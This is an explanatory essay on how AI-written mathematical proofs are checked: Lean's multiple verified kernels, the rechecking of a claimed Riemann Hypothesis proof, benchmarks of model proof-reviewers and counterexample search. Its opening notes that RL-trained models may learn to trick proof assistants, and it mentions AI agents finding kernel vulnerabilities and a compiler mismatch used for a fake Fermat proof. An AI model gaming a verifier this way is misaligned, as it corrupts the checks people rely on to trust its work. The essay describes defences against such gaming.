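Human authors rarely try to trick a proof assistant, but language models trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do so without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever gets a proof accepted. Buzzard's post mentions this worry. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including its kernel.

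His post describes what the developers changed. Lean 4.35.0 has a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. A stricter mode runs four additional kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, says having several kernels is useful because disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would not reveal.

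One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory satisfies all of them. No structure satisfies a contradiction, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns the kernel into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

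### Rechecking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

These tools soon had a large proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

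Buzzard had published a test for such claims eight days earlier. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists the test's four questions: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answers each question.

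The statement was the easiest part to review, because Alpöge did not write it. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, had described it more than a year before the proof. Dozens of people then compiled the library and got the same export file, which records the raw proof without the programs that produced it. Checking this file keeps any malicious code in the original source away from the checkers.

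A theorem with the right name could still state the wrong thing, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code. Volunteers therefore wrote a short separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file. To know what the 17 million lines prove, a reader needs to read only this statement and the Mathlib definitions it depends on.

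Sutherland (2026) provides the most detailed log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He ran his checks at MIT with Claude Code and examined five main theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no "sorry" remains in their proofs or in any result those proofs use. The table combines his results with those in the communities' statement.

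| Checker | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules in Sutherland's replay |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted every compiled module |
| con-leche | Accepted the full export |
| con-ron | Accepted the export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities |

The list of axioms also shows that the Riemann proof does not use a known bug outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code that affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof. A proof can use that mismatch only if it relies on the compiler's results, which adds an extra axiom to the list, and the Riemann proof has no extra axioms.

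Some checks were still running after the announcement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for the official kernel to recheck the full export, although it had already accepted every module separately. A day earlier, the communities had listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Many people were running the same checks on different machines, so someone else may have finished first.

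Claude had a part in both the proof and con-leche, so that checker is less independent than it looks, but other developers wrote nanoda and lean4lean. An error would now have to get past programs with different designs in different languages. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero".

Less is documented about the rechecking of the Fermat proof. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a secondary account, reports that Lean checked the proof against the standard axioms and that a comparison tool matched its statement with the one in Mathlib. For both theorems, it is unusually easy to check that the formal statement is faithful, because the statements are short and use definitions that mathematicians had already vetted. When a theorem is about concepts that a paper has just introduced, someone has to check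 the new definitions too.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the proof's methods to other mathematicians.

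## How reliably can a model find an error by reading a proof?

More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code, so for now someone has to read their proofs. If a model does this by reasoning alone, the result is an argued review. Such reviews find many errors, but in the 2026 tests even strong models accepted a sizeable share of faulty proofs. The models that accepted the fewest faulty proofs also rejected many correct ones.

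### From a proof to a verdict

A reviewer agent needs at least the statement and the proof. In competition mathematics, it may also get a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to parts of the argument. A reviewer of a new lemma usually has neither, because nobody has proved the lemma before.

The simplest procedure is to have the model read the whole proof and give a single verdict with reasons. But plausible text around a flaw can make the flaw look plausible too. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls this "context poisoning" and tries to prevent it by making an agent account for every step separately.

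Sun's agent divides the proof into the smallest steps that assert something new. For each step, it writes a longer argument that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It also lists what the step relies on: facts from the proof, results from outside it, and routine rules such as substitution. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies.

Sun illustrates this with the standard proof that √2 is irrational. The proof assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so a² = 2b² and a² is even, and concludes that a is even. This step uses two facts from the proof itself (a is an integer and a² is even) and one rule from outside it (an integer is even if its square is even).

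Replacing √2 with √4 shows more clearly why it helps to write out the rule. The same argument then "proves" that √4, which is 2, is irrational. The only inference that fails is that 4 divides a because 4 divides a². To support it, the agent would have to write that every integer whose square is a multiple of 4 is itself a multiple of 4. Once that rule is written out, it is easy to see that 2 is a counterexample.

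Each step starts as "open". The agent marks it "verified" once the longer argument is complete and every outside result has support. It marks the step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then check whether the objection is real. If the objection concerns only wording or a standard convention, the agent changes the step back to "open". The agent accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives this check, or if five attempts in a row make no progress on the open steps. The agent can therefore reject a proof without showing that any statement in it is false, which is appropriate when the fault is a gap.

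### A test on 21 research-level proofs

In June 2026, Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs, of which experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. The proofs answer questions from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. To get credit for an invalid proof, a reviewer had to reject it and locate a faulty step. Sun compared the agent with three simpler procedures that used the same model, GPT-5.4. The table gives averages over three runs of each procedure.

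| Procedure | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Invalid proofs missed (of 10) | Correct results (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 2.67 | 2.33 | 16 |
| Single judgement in Codex, with a strict prompt | 3.67 | 2 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Step-level verification | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Step-level verification correctly classified 8 of the 11 valid proofs and all 10 invalid ones. It outperformed a single judgement only on the invalid proofs. Sun concludes that the detailed rules about dependencies are indispensable, but the sentence-by-sentence reviewer classified the same number of proofs correctly, 18 of 21, without them. With the rules, step-level verification missed one fewer error but rejected one more valid proof. The rest of the improvement could have come from splitting the proof, returning to open steps and investigating alleged flaws, which both methods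 do.

With so few proofs, even a perfect score on the invalid ones is weak evidence of a low error rate. A reviewer that passes a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time, since 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. For valid proofs, three rejections out of 11 give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 61% for the false-rejection rate. The agent's verdicts were stable across the three runs, but the repeated runs added no new proofs. Several of the 21 proofs also answer the same question, so they are not fully independent.

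The First Proof material is public, so models may have seen it in training. Sun discarded any run whose log showed contact with the material, but the logs don't cover training. Given a one-line prompt to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material. If it had not, a one-line prompt with a different model did better than the step-level procedure.

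One invalid proof, written by the Google DeepMind system Aletheia, shows why single judgements failed. All three simpler procedures repeatedly passed it. The proof uses the Euler characteristic, which for a shape built from finitely many cells (points, edges, faces and so on) is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional cells. If a second shape covers the first k times, it has k times as many cells of each dimension, so its Euler characteristic is k times as large. Aletheia's proof applied this familiar rule to spaces with infinitely many cells, where the counting argument fails and the rule is not true in general. Sun reports that counterexamples were hard to find online and that GPT-5.4 could not provide one.

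Sun then ran the step-level agent ten more times on a shortened version of that proof. The agent rejected the proof nine times and passed it once, after marking the faulty step as valid without checking it carefully. When the agent correctly called the step flawed, it gave a bad reason. It argued that the step contradicted facts established earlier, but the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

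### Rejections for too much rigour

The step-level agent rejected three valid proofs because each relied on an unstated convention. Two of them addressed a problem about a positive semidefinite matrix and inverted entries of the matrix one by one, which is impossible if a diagonal entry is zero. The definition allows a zero there, as in the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The experts had assumed positive diagonal entries, as is usual for the matrices that arise in that field.

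The third proof concerned subgroups of a semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, and the agent refused to add the assumption.

Whether these rejections were mistakes depends partly on what the agent's review was for. Sun calls them "pedantic hyper-rigor", which is fair for a paper whose readers share the conventions. The same objections could be useful in a formal project such as the Fermat run, where reviewers judged each statement as written.

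The agent did accept the Lie group proof when Sun supplied the missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. It had marked one formula as flawed because a published theorem seemed to require a different coefficient. When it reread the source, it found that the theorem dealt with a different construction, so it withdrew the objection and reopened the step. It then found support for the two outside results that were still missing, and the remaining steps followed from those.

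### Reviewing longer proofs in parts

In a long paper, a reviewer may have to compare a step with a condition stated many pages earlier. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that any other modules cited in it are correct. The amount of text in each check therefore stays roughly constant as the proof gets longer. A final call to the model filters out objections that aren't serious enough to count.

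One example comes from a solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem. The solution showed early on that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier condition and contains both signs. The module for the later lemma placed the lemma's proof next to the result it cited, and the model detected that the proof required a stronger result.

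Rewriting can also introduce errors or fix existing ones without noting it, so the procedure includes an optional comparison with the original text. On competition proofs, rewriting helped even when the model then judged the result in a single call, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making premises explicit rather than from the separate checks.

For a harder test, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs, both the modular reviewer and a single-judgement reviewer missed roughly 40% of the errors, although the modular one found more. Some of the other errors the reviewers reported may also have been real, because the papers' authors may not have found them all.

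Referee reports on a later batch of First Proof solutions provided a more complete list of errors. Barkallah and colleagues kept the 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. These contained 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modular reviewer found 66% of them, and the single-judgement reviewer found 54%. About a quarter of each reviewer's complaints matched nothing in the referee reports. Both reviewers' prompts also included instructions to look for counterexamples, so the reviews did not rely on argument alone.

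*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system whose agents build a graph of how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another. The agents check each proof, look for inconsistencies across the paper and search for counterexamples, recording their findings as they go. The resulting report lists gaps, hidden assumptions, invalid inferences, inconsistent notation and failures that involve more than one lemma. For example, the proof of a theorem might apply a lemma to a case that the lemma's hypotheses exclude. Each proof could look sound by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare the two to see the problem.

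The developers tested the system on a curated set of mathematics and machine-learning theory papers. Some had errors planted for the test, which make it possible to count misses exactly, and some had natural errors, which are closer to what a referee meets. The abstract reports that the system detected errors but doesn't give the number of papers, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show whether the graph leads to better reviews than Barkallah and colleagues' modules.

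Splitting a proof can also fail before the review starts. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had open-weight models rewrite answers as a series of steps. Other models then served as judges, certifying an answer or declining to. Of 88 completed problems in a diagnostic sample, 52 ended because the rewriting had produced an invalid proof structure, so no judge saw them. Counting these abstentions as rejections would make the judges look stricter than they were.

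Certification brought little benefit on easy problems. On a problem set that the models could already nearly solve, accuracy rose by at most 5 percentage points, while the share of problems with a certified answer fell by 13 to 27 points. Across all the tests, 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key. When Gupta and colleagues asked other models to audit the certified proofs, they accepted only 61–68%. A correct answer can come with a faulty proof, but the auditors may also have been wrong, and no human expert or proof assistant checked their verdicts.

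### Comparing models with human graders

An automatic grader can agree closely with human graders on average and still make many mistakes on individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic grader called ProofAutoGrader. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with human grades on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But in an average, a grade that is too high for one solution can cancel out a grade that is too low for another. The paper recommends that humans still check individual results.

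*Hyperagents* (2026) reports that ProofAutoGrader recognised about 92% of the correct solutions but also marked as correct 98 solutions that humans had graded only "almost" correct. In a chain of lemmas, each of those 98 would be a false acceptance. Another AI system automatically developed a revised grader that reduced the number of these errors to 70, but the share of correct solutions it recognised was 6 percentage points lower.

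Human graders don't fully agree either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level problems, pairs of graders gave the same mark on a scale from 0 to 3 in 56% of cases. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and differed by at most one point on 85%. A model that disagrees with one expert's mark may therefore agree with another's.

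Ospanov and colleagues prepared 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in correct proofs. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the condition most like reviewing a new lemma, the best model reached 0.53. With the aids, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

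For a prover agent deciding whether to use a lemma, the proof's validity matters more than partial marks. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate rates for accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones. Its test has 888 model-written proofs of problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, each labelled valid or invalid by experts. The table shows five of the eleven general-purpose models in the July 2026 study. The last column counts a rejection only if another model judged that its explanation agreed with the experts' analysis.

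| Model | False rejections (share of valid proofs) | False acceptances (share of invalid proofs) | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

No model did well on both valid and invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof but accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly three-quarters of the invalid proofs but also rejected a fifth of the valid ones. It gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. An agent that tried to repair a proof using such a review could change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

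Kong and colleagues classified GPT-5.5's mistakes and found the same excess of rigour as in Sun's study. In 94 of 95 valid proofs that it rejected, it had mistaken conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation for serious errors. Of the 112 invalid proofs that it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

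On 31 exam problems, models' skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to their overall performance at reviewing them. Models that wrote better proofs caught more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but this was offset by a tendency to accept fewer valid ones. GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of error in other models' proofs that it seldom made in its own.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would err on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which repeated reviews by another model had disagreed. Tests on solved problems, however, can overstate a reviewer's ability, because a strong model may solve the problem itself and compare the results. Nie and colleagues chose weaker models as reviewers to study problems that the reviewers could not solve themselves.

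A proof's appearance can also influence the verdict. On *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, the older model Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. It also wrongly passed 74.8% of flawed proofs.

### What a verdict is worth

How far to trust a reviewer's verdict depends on both the reviewer's error rates and the share of statements under review that are false. Suppose agents have written 1,000 statements and 20% of them are false. A reviewer catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones.

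| Verdict | False statements | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Rejected | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 accepted statements, 40 (5.3%) are false. The reviewer has removed most of the false statements, but 80 of the 240 statements it rejected are true. A third of its rejections are therefore mistakes, even though it rejects only one true statement in ten.

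The same reviewer gives very different results if the share of false statements changes. If only 2% are false, the reviewer rejects 16 false statements and 98 true ones, so 86% of its rejections are mistakes. If 80% are false, it accepts 160 false statements and 180 true ones, so almost half of what it accepts is false.

The rates that Kong and colleagues measured illustrate the choice between a strict and a lenient reviewer, although they come from unusually difficult proofs. At these rates, if 20% of statements were false, 7.8% of the statements GPT-5.5 accepted would be false, and 54% of its rejections would be mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.8, the more lenient reviewer, these figures would be 13.9% and 28%.

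Strictness matters more in an informal project than in a formal one. But a strict reviewer produces many false alarms, and agents that act on all of them will rewrite or abandon a lot of correct work. Investigating each objection, as in Sun's procedure, is less wasteful if the investigation can tell real errors from false alarms.

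## What does a counterexample settle that an argument does not?

A reviewer who objects to a lemma can support the objection with a counterexample or an argument. Another agent can recheck a counterexample quickly, but an argument takes longer to follow and may be wrong, as GPT-5.5's false rejections showed.

### Forty primes and a square

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, and every value up to n = 39 is prime. But n = 40 gives

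40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41² = 1,681.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. This one case refutes the claim that the formula gives a prime for every non-negative integer n, and anyone can recheck it by multiplying 41 by itself. The forty earlier successes don't prove the general claim. A reviewer who stopped at n = 39 would have seen a false statement pass every check.

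Suppose an agent submits the claim with a proof that lists the first ten values and asserts that the pattern continues. A reviewer can correctly object that the last step does not follow. This objection shows that the proof fails but leaves open whether the claim is true, so the agent might spend hours looking for a better proof. Once the agent knows that the claim is false for n = 40, it can stop looking.

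An argument can also refute a statement, such as the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. If n is a positive multiple of 41, then 41 divides n², n and 41, so it divides their sum. The sum is larger than 41 and therefore not prime. This disproof is as conclusive as a counterexample, and it also gives one, since the sum is 41 × 43 when n = 41. This argument is short, but one in a research project might take pages, and someone would have to review those too.

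*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry between proof and disproof in logical terms. The statement "for every x, P(x)" is false exactly when P(x) fails for some x, so one such x is enough to disprove it, while a proof has to cover every x.

### When checking cases does amount to a proof

The forty computations do prove the narrower claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39, because they cover every case. Sometimes a finite number of cases also covers an infinite range. Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a harness built mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that proved an inequality this way. The inequality concerns nine positive numbers arranged in a circle:

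(x₁ − x₂)/(x₂ + x₃) + (x₂ − x₃)/(x₃ + x₄) + … + (x₉ − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.

The nine numbers can be chosen in infinitely many ways, but if the circle starts at the largest, the other eight can come in only 8! = 40,320 orders of size. For each order, the agents' program rewrote the inequality as a polynomial in the gaps between successive sizes. Gaps cannot be negative, so if all the coefficients are positive, the polynomial cannot be negative. This test settled 36,815 of the orders, and two other methods settled the remaining 3,505.

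Two episodes show how little an incomplete check proves. After the program had verified 1,152 orders, the agents noticed patterns and proposed a general rule that would have shortened the work, but the rule was false. Later, the program could not certify order number 5,916. An agent assigned to look for counterexamples found none in that order. Cao and colleagues note that this did not prove the inequality there, and another agent had to write a separate proof.

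### Looking for a counterexample

Suppose the statement under review is that every prime p divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1. It holds for p = 3, 5 and 7, which give 3, 15 and 63. A sensible search for a counterexample starts with boundary and degenerate cases, such as the smallest allowed value, zero, the empty set or two points that coincide, because an author who forgets a hypothesis has often overlooked a case like these. Here the smallest allowed value is p = 2, which gives 2¹ − 1 = 1. Since 2 does not divide 1, the statement is false.

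The reviewer then has to confirm that the case meets every hypothesis. The only hypothesis here is that p is prime, and 2 is prime. Since 2¹ − 1 = 1, which 2 does not divide, the statement is false as written, although it becomes a standard theorem if p has to be odd. The number 9 does not divide 2⁸ − 1 = 255 either, but it is not a counterexample because it is not prime.

If a claim holds in every boundary case, a reviewer has to search more widely for a counterexample. For example, the converse of Fermat's little theorem for base 2 says that any n greater than 1 that divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is prime. This holds for every n up to 340 but fails for n = 341, which is 11 × 31. A program finds this case almost instantly, and a person can confirm it by hand. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves remainder 1. The same is true of 2³⁴⁰, which is the 34th power of 2¹⁰, so 341 divides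 2³⁴⁰ − 1.

Finally, another agent should recheck the case without relying on the first agent's working. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), an evaluation of language models on randomly sampled conjectures, includes a prompt for this task. The reviewer must treat the supplied derivation as untrusted, check the hypotheses and recompute the decisive quantities from the original definitions, then declare the counterexample verified, invalid or inconclusive. To declare it invalid, the reviewer must show that a hypothesis fails or that the conclusion holds in that case. A mistake in the derivation is not enough. For example, 341 still refutes the statement even if the agent that proposed it wrongly factored it as 13 × 27.

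Programs can also choose which cases to test. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a system that proves computer programs correct and tests its goals automatically before trying to prove them. Across three benchmarks with 427 tasks, these tests found counterexamples to 47, so about one task in nine was false as stated. Statements about program correctness suit automatic testing because they are usually about numbers, lists and other inputs that a program can generate.

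### When the computation misleads

Many lemmas have no small cases to try. One example is the false claim about infinite spaces in Sun's test, for which GPT-5.4 could not provide a counterexample. Li and colleagues mention two established tools that search for counterexamples to formal statements, one for Lean and one for the proof assistant Isabelle, but say that the complexity of higher-order logic limits both. A reviewer can sometimes substitute a simpler object, such as the circle for an abelian scheme in the cancellation error of Day 11, but must then show that the original lemma allows a case of the same kind.

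Rounding can produce a false counterexample. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and 2⁵⁸ − 1 has 18. A program that tests the corrected theorem for p = 59 in this arithmetic will round 2⁵⁸ − 1 to 2⁵⁸. No odd prime divides a power of 2, so the program will report that the theorem fails. The same error makes the program miss 341, the real counterexample to the converse, because it rounds 2³⁴⁰ − 1 to 2³⁴⁰, which 341 does not divide. Exact whole-number arithmetic avoids both mistakes.

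Even correct results can mislead if they cover too small a range. Chang (2026), in *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration*, reports a case of this from work with Claude and GPT models on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Chang does not claim to have proved the conjecture.

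For each whole number M, Chang builds a graph from the remainders that odd numbers leave on division by 2ᴹ. Arrows follow the rule while a running budget indicates that the number has not fallen clearly below its starting value. If the graph has no loops, a number can stay in it for only a limited number of steps. The graph has no loops for M = 6 to 9, has loops for M = 10 to 12, and has none for M = 13 to 19.

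Someone who stopped at M = 9 would have had four successes in a row for a false general claim. Chang conjectures that no loops occur from M = 13 onwards, even if the graph also includes arrows for numbers that leave it and come back. For this larger graph, the evidence covers only M = 13 to 17. Chang also found that each loop at M = 10, 11 and 12 breaks when M increases by one. This gives some reason to expect the pattern to last, but it does not prove that no new loop will form at a larger M.

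### A refuted lemma about sparse polynomials

The MechMath agents refuted a lemma from a published paper with a counterexample that no small test would have reached. The lemma is about sparse polynomials, which have few terms but may have enormous exponents. Computers store them as short lists of terms. In *Essentially Optimal Sparse Polynomial Multiplication*, Giorgi, Grenet and Perret du Cray (2020) described their method as the first to multiply two sparse polynomials in time nearly proportional to the size of the input and output.

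One part of the method in *Quasi-linear Time Multiplication of Sparse Polynomials with Integer Coefficients* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the exponents by picking a random prime p from a certain range and replacing each exponent with its remainder on division by p. The paper explains that Lemma 4.7(ii) guarantees, with a stated probability, that multiplying the reduced polynomials produces no more terms than the true product has.

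According to Cao and colleagues, the refutation began with an audit. One agent traced the earlier results that the proof relied on, while another examined its definitions, and together they singled out the lemma. The counterexample hunter then tried different parameters and settled on N = 10²⁰ with

F = (1 − Xᴺ)⁴ and G = (1 + Xᴺ)⁴.

Their product, (1 − X²ᴺ)⁴, has five terms. For these polynomials and the agents' chosen failure probability, the method draws p from the primes between about 401,000 and 802,000, and the lemma guarantees success with probability at least 3/4.

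Huang and colleagues work out the case p = 401,101. In the true product, the X²ᴺ term has coefficient −4, the sum of 12 from multiplying 1 by 6X²ᴺ in both possible ways and −16 from multiplying −4Xᴺ by 4Xᴺ. After shrinking, the exponent 2N becomes 154,777 and N becomes 277,939. The 12 then has exponent 154,777, but the −16 has exponent 2 × 277,939 = 555,878. These exponents differ by p, so the 12 and the −16 no longer combine, and one term becomes two. The same happens to the X⁶ᴺ term, so the five terms become seven.

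The lemma allows up to a quarter of the primes to fail, so this prime alone does not refute it. An agent therefore enumerated all 30,182 primes in the range.

| Terms after shrinking and multiplying | Number of primes | Share of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,495 | 24.8% |
| 7 | 17,698 | 58.6% |
| 8 | 4,989 | 16.5% |

The lemma's condition holds for only 24.8% of the primes instead of at least 75%. A short argument supports the count. The product keeps its five terms exactly when the remainder of N on division by p is less than p/4, which should happen for about a quarter of the primes if the remainders are spread evenly. A bug in the enumeration would be unlikely to produce a figure so close to the prediction.

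The lemma would have looked sound for small values of N. For N = 1,000 and the same failure probability, the method would choose a prime above about 74,900. The largest exponent in F or G would be 4,000, so shrinking would leave every exponent unchanged and the lemma would hold for every prime in the range. The agents needed a number well above the primes, which they could infer from how the terms split. They may not have needed one as large as 10²⁰, though Cao and colleagues present the scale of the counterexample as remarkable.

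According to Huang and colleagues, the counterexample shows that the lemma is false and that the published proof of the main theorem therefore fails. It does not rule out a repaired method, and they reach the same speed with a different approach.

The refutation is easy to confirm, because the case p = 401,101 needs only school algebra and Huang and colleagues have published a program for the enumeration. The evidence for how the agents found it is weaker, because that account comes from the system's developers. Neither paper reports how many lemmas the agents audited or how many sound ones they suspected.

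### Training models to disprove

*Learning to Disprove* describes how to train models to find counterexamples and prove them correct in Lean. The Lean proof removes some of the risks of a computed check, because Lean's kernel verifies that the counterexample meets the hypotheses and that the conclusion fails. Li and colleagues' main difficulty was a shortage of examples, since the only dataset made for the purpose had 1,216 problems, all in ordinary language.

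Removing hypotheses from theorems that already had formal proofs produced more problems. Suppose it is a theorem that C(x) holds whenever H₁(x) and H₂(x) hold. Without H₁, the claim may be false, and the model's task is to find an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. A program turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 problems this way. Some of these problems have no solution, because a theorem may remain true without a hypothesis that its proof used.

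One theorem concerns a sequence of whole numbers in which, from the fifth term on,

x(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) + x(n − 3) − x(n − 4).

The statement says that if x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. The rule gives x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103. If the assumption about x(13) is removed, a sequence with x(13) = 420 is a counterexample, because its x(14) is 523.

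Any counterexample to this weakened claim must have x(13) = 420, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In general, a counterexample must violate the hypothesis the program removed. Li and colleagues use this to give partial credit, so a model can learn from a problem it has not fully solved. Proving that the proposed case refutes the weakened claim earns a reward of 0.8, and proving that it violates the removed hypothesis earns 0.2. On held-out problems, the first-attempt success rate reached about 49%, compared with 43% when only full solutions earned a reward.

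The system uses two small models. Qwen3 8B proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B writes the Lean proof. Over 56 rounds, the models attempted batches of problems, Lean checked the proofs, and Li and colleagues trained both models on the successful attempts. They then compared the trained pair with nine other models on three sets of problems.

| Problems | Solved by the trained pair at the first attempt | Best other model |
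|---|---|---|
| 1,058 from textbooks of counterexamples | 222 | 127 |
| About 3,000 steps from attempted proofs | 213 | 144 |
| About 3,000 automatic translations into Lean | 174 | 111 |

The steps from attempted proofs are the closest to what a reviewer agent sees. The pair refuted only about 7% of them at the first attempt, but some of the remaining steps may be true, so this figure is not the share of errors it caught. The comparison models were mostly small or released in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

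Most of the improvement came from better formal proofs. Before training, the two models solved 14.1% of the textbook problems at the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 15.2%, while training only the model that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%. Training both raised it to 20.9%. For these models, proving in Lean that a counterexample works seems to have been a bigger obstacle than thinking of one.

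The paper also reports failures. The proposing model often made mistakes in simple calculations. In one printed output, it offered a solution in which x(14) was the complex number −110 + 321i, although the sequence must consist of whole numbers. The proving model sometimes ignored the proposed counterexample and proved that a different one existed. Lean would rightly accept such a proof, but the reward would then go to a proposal that might be wrong.

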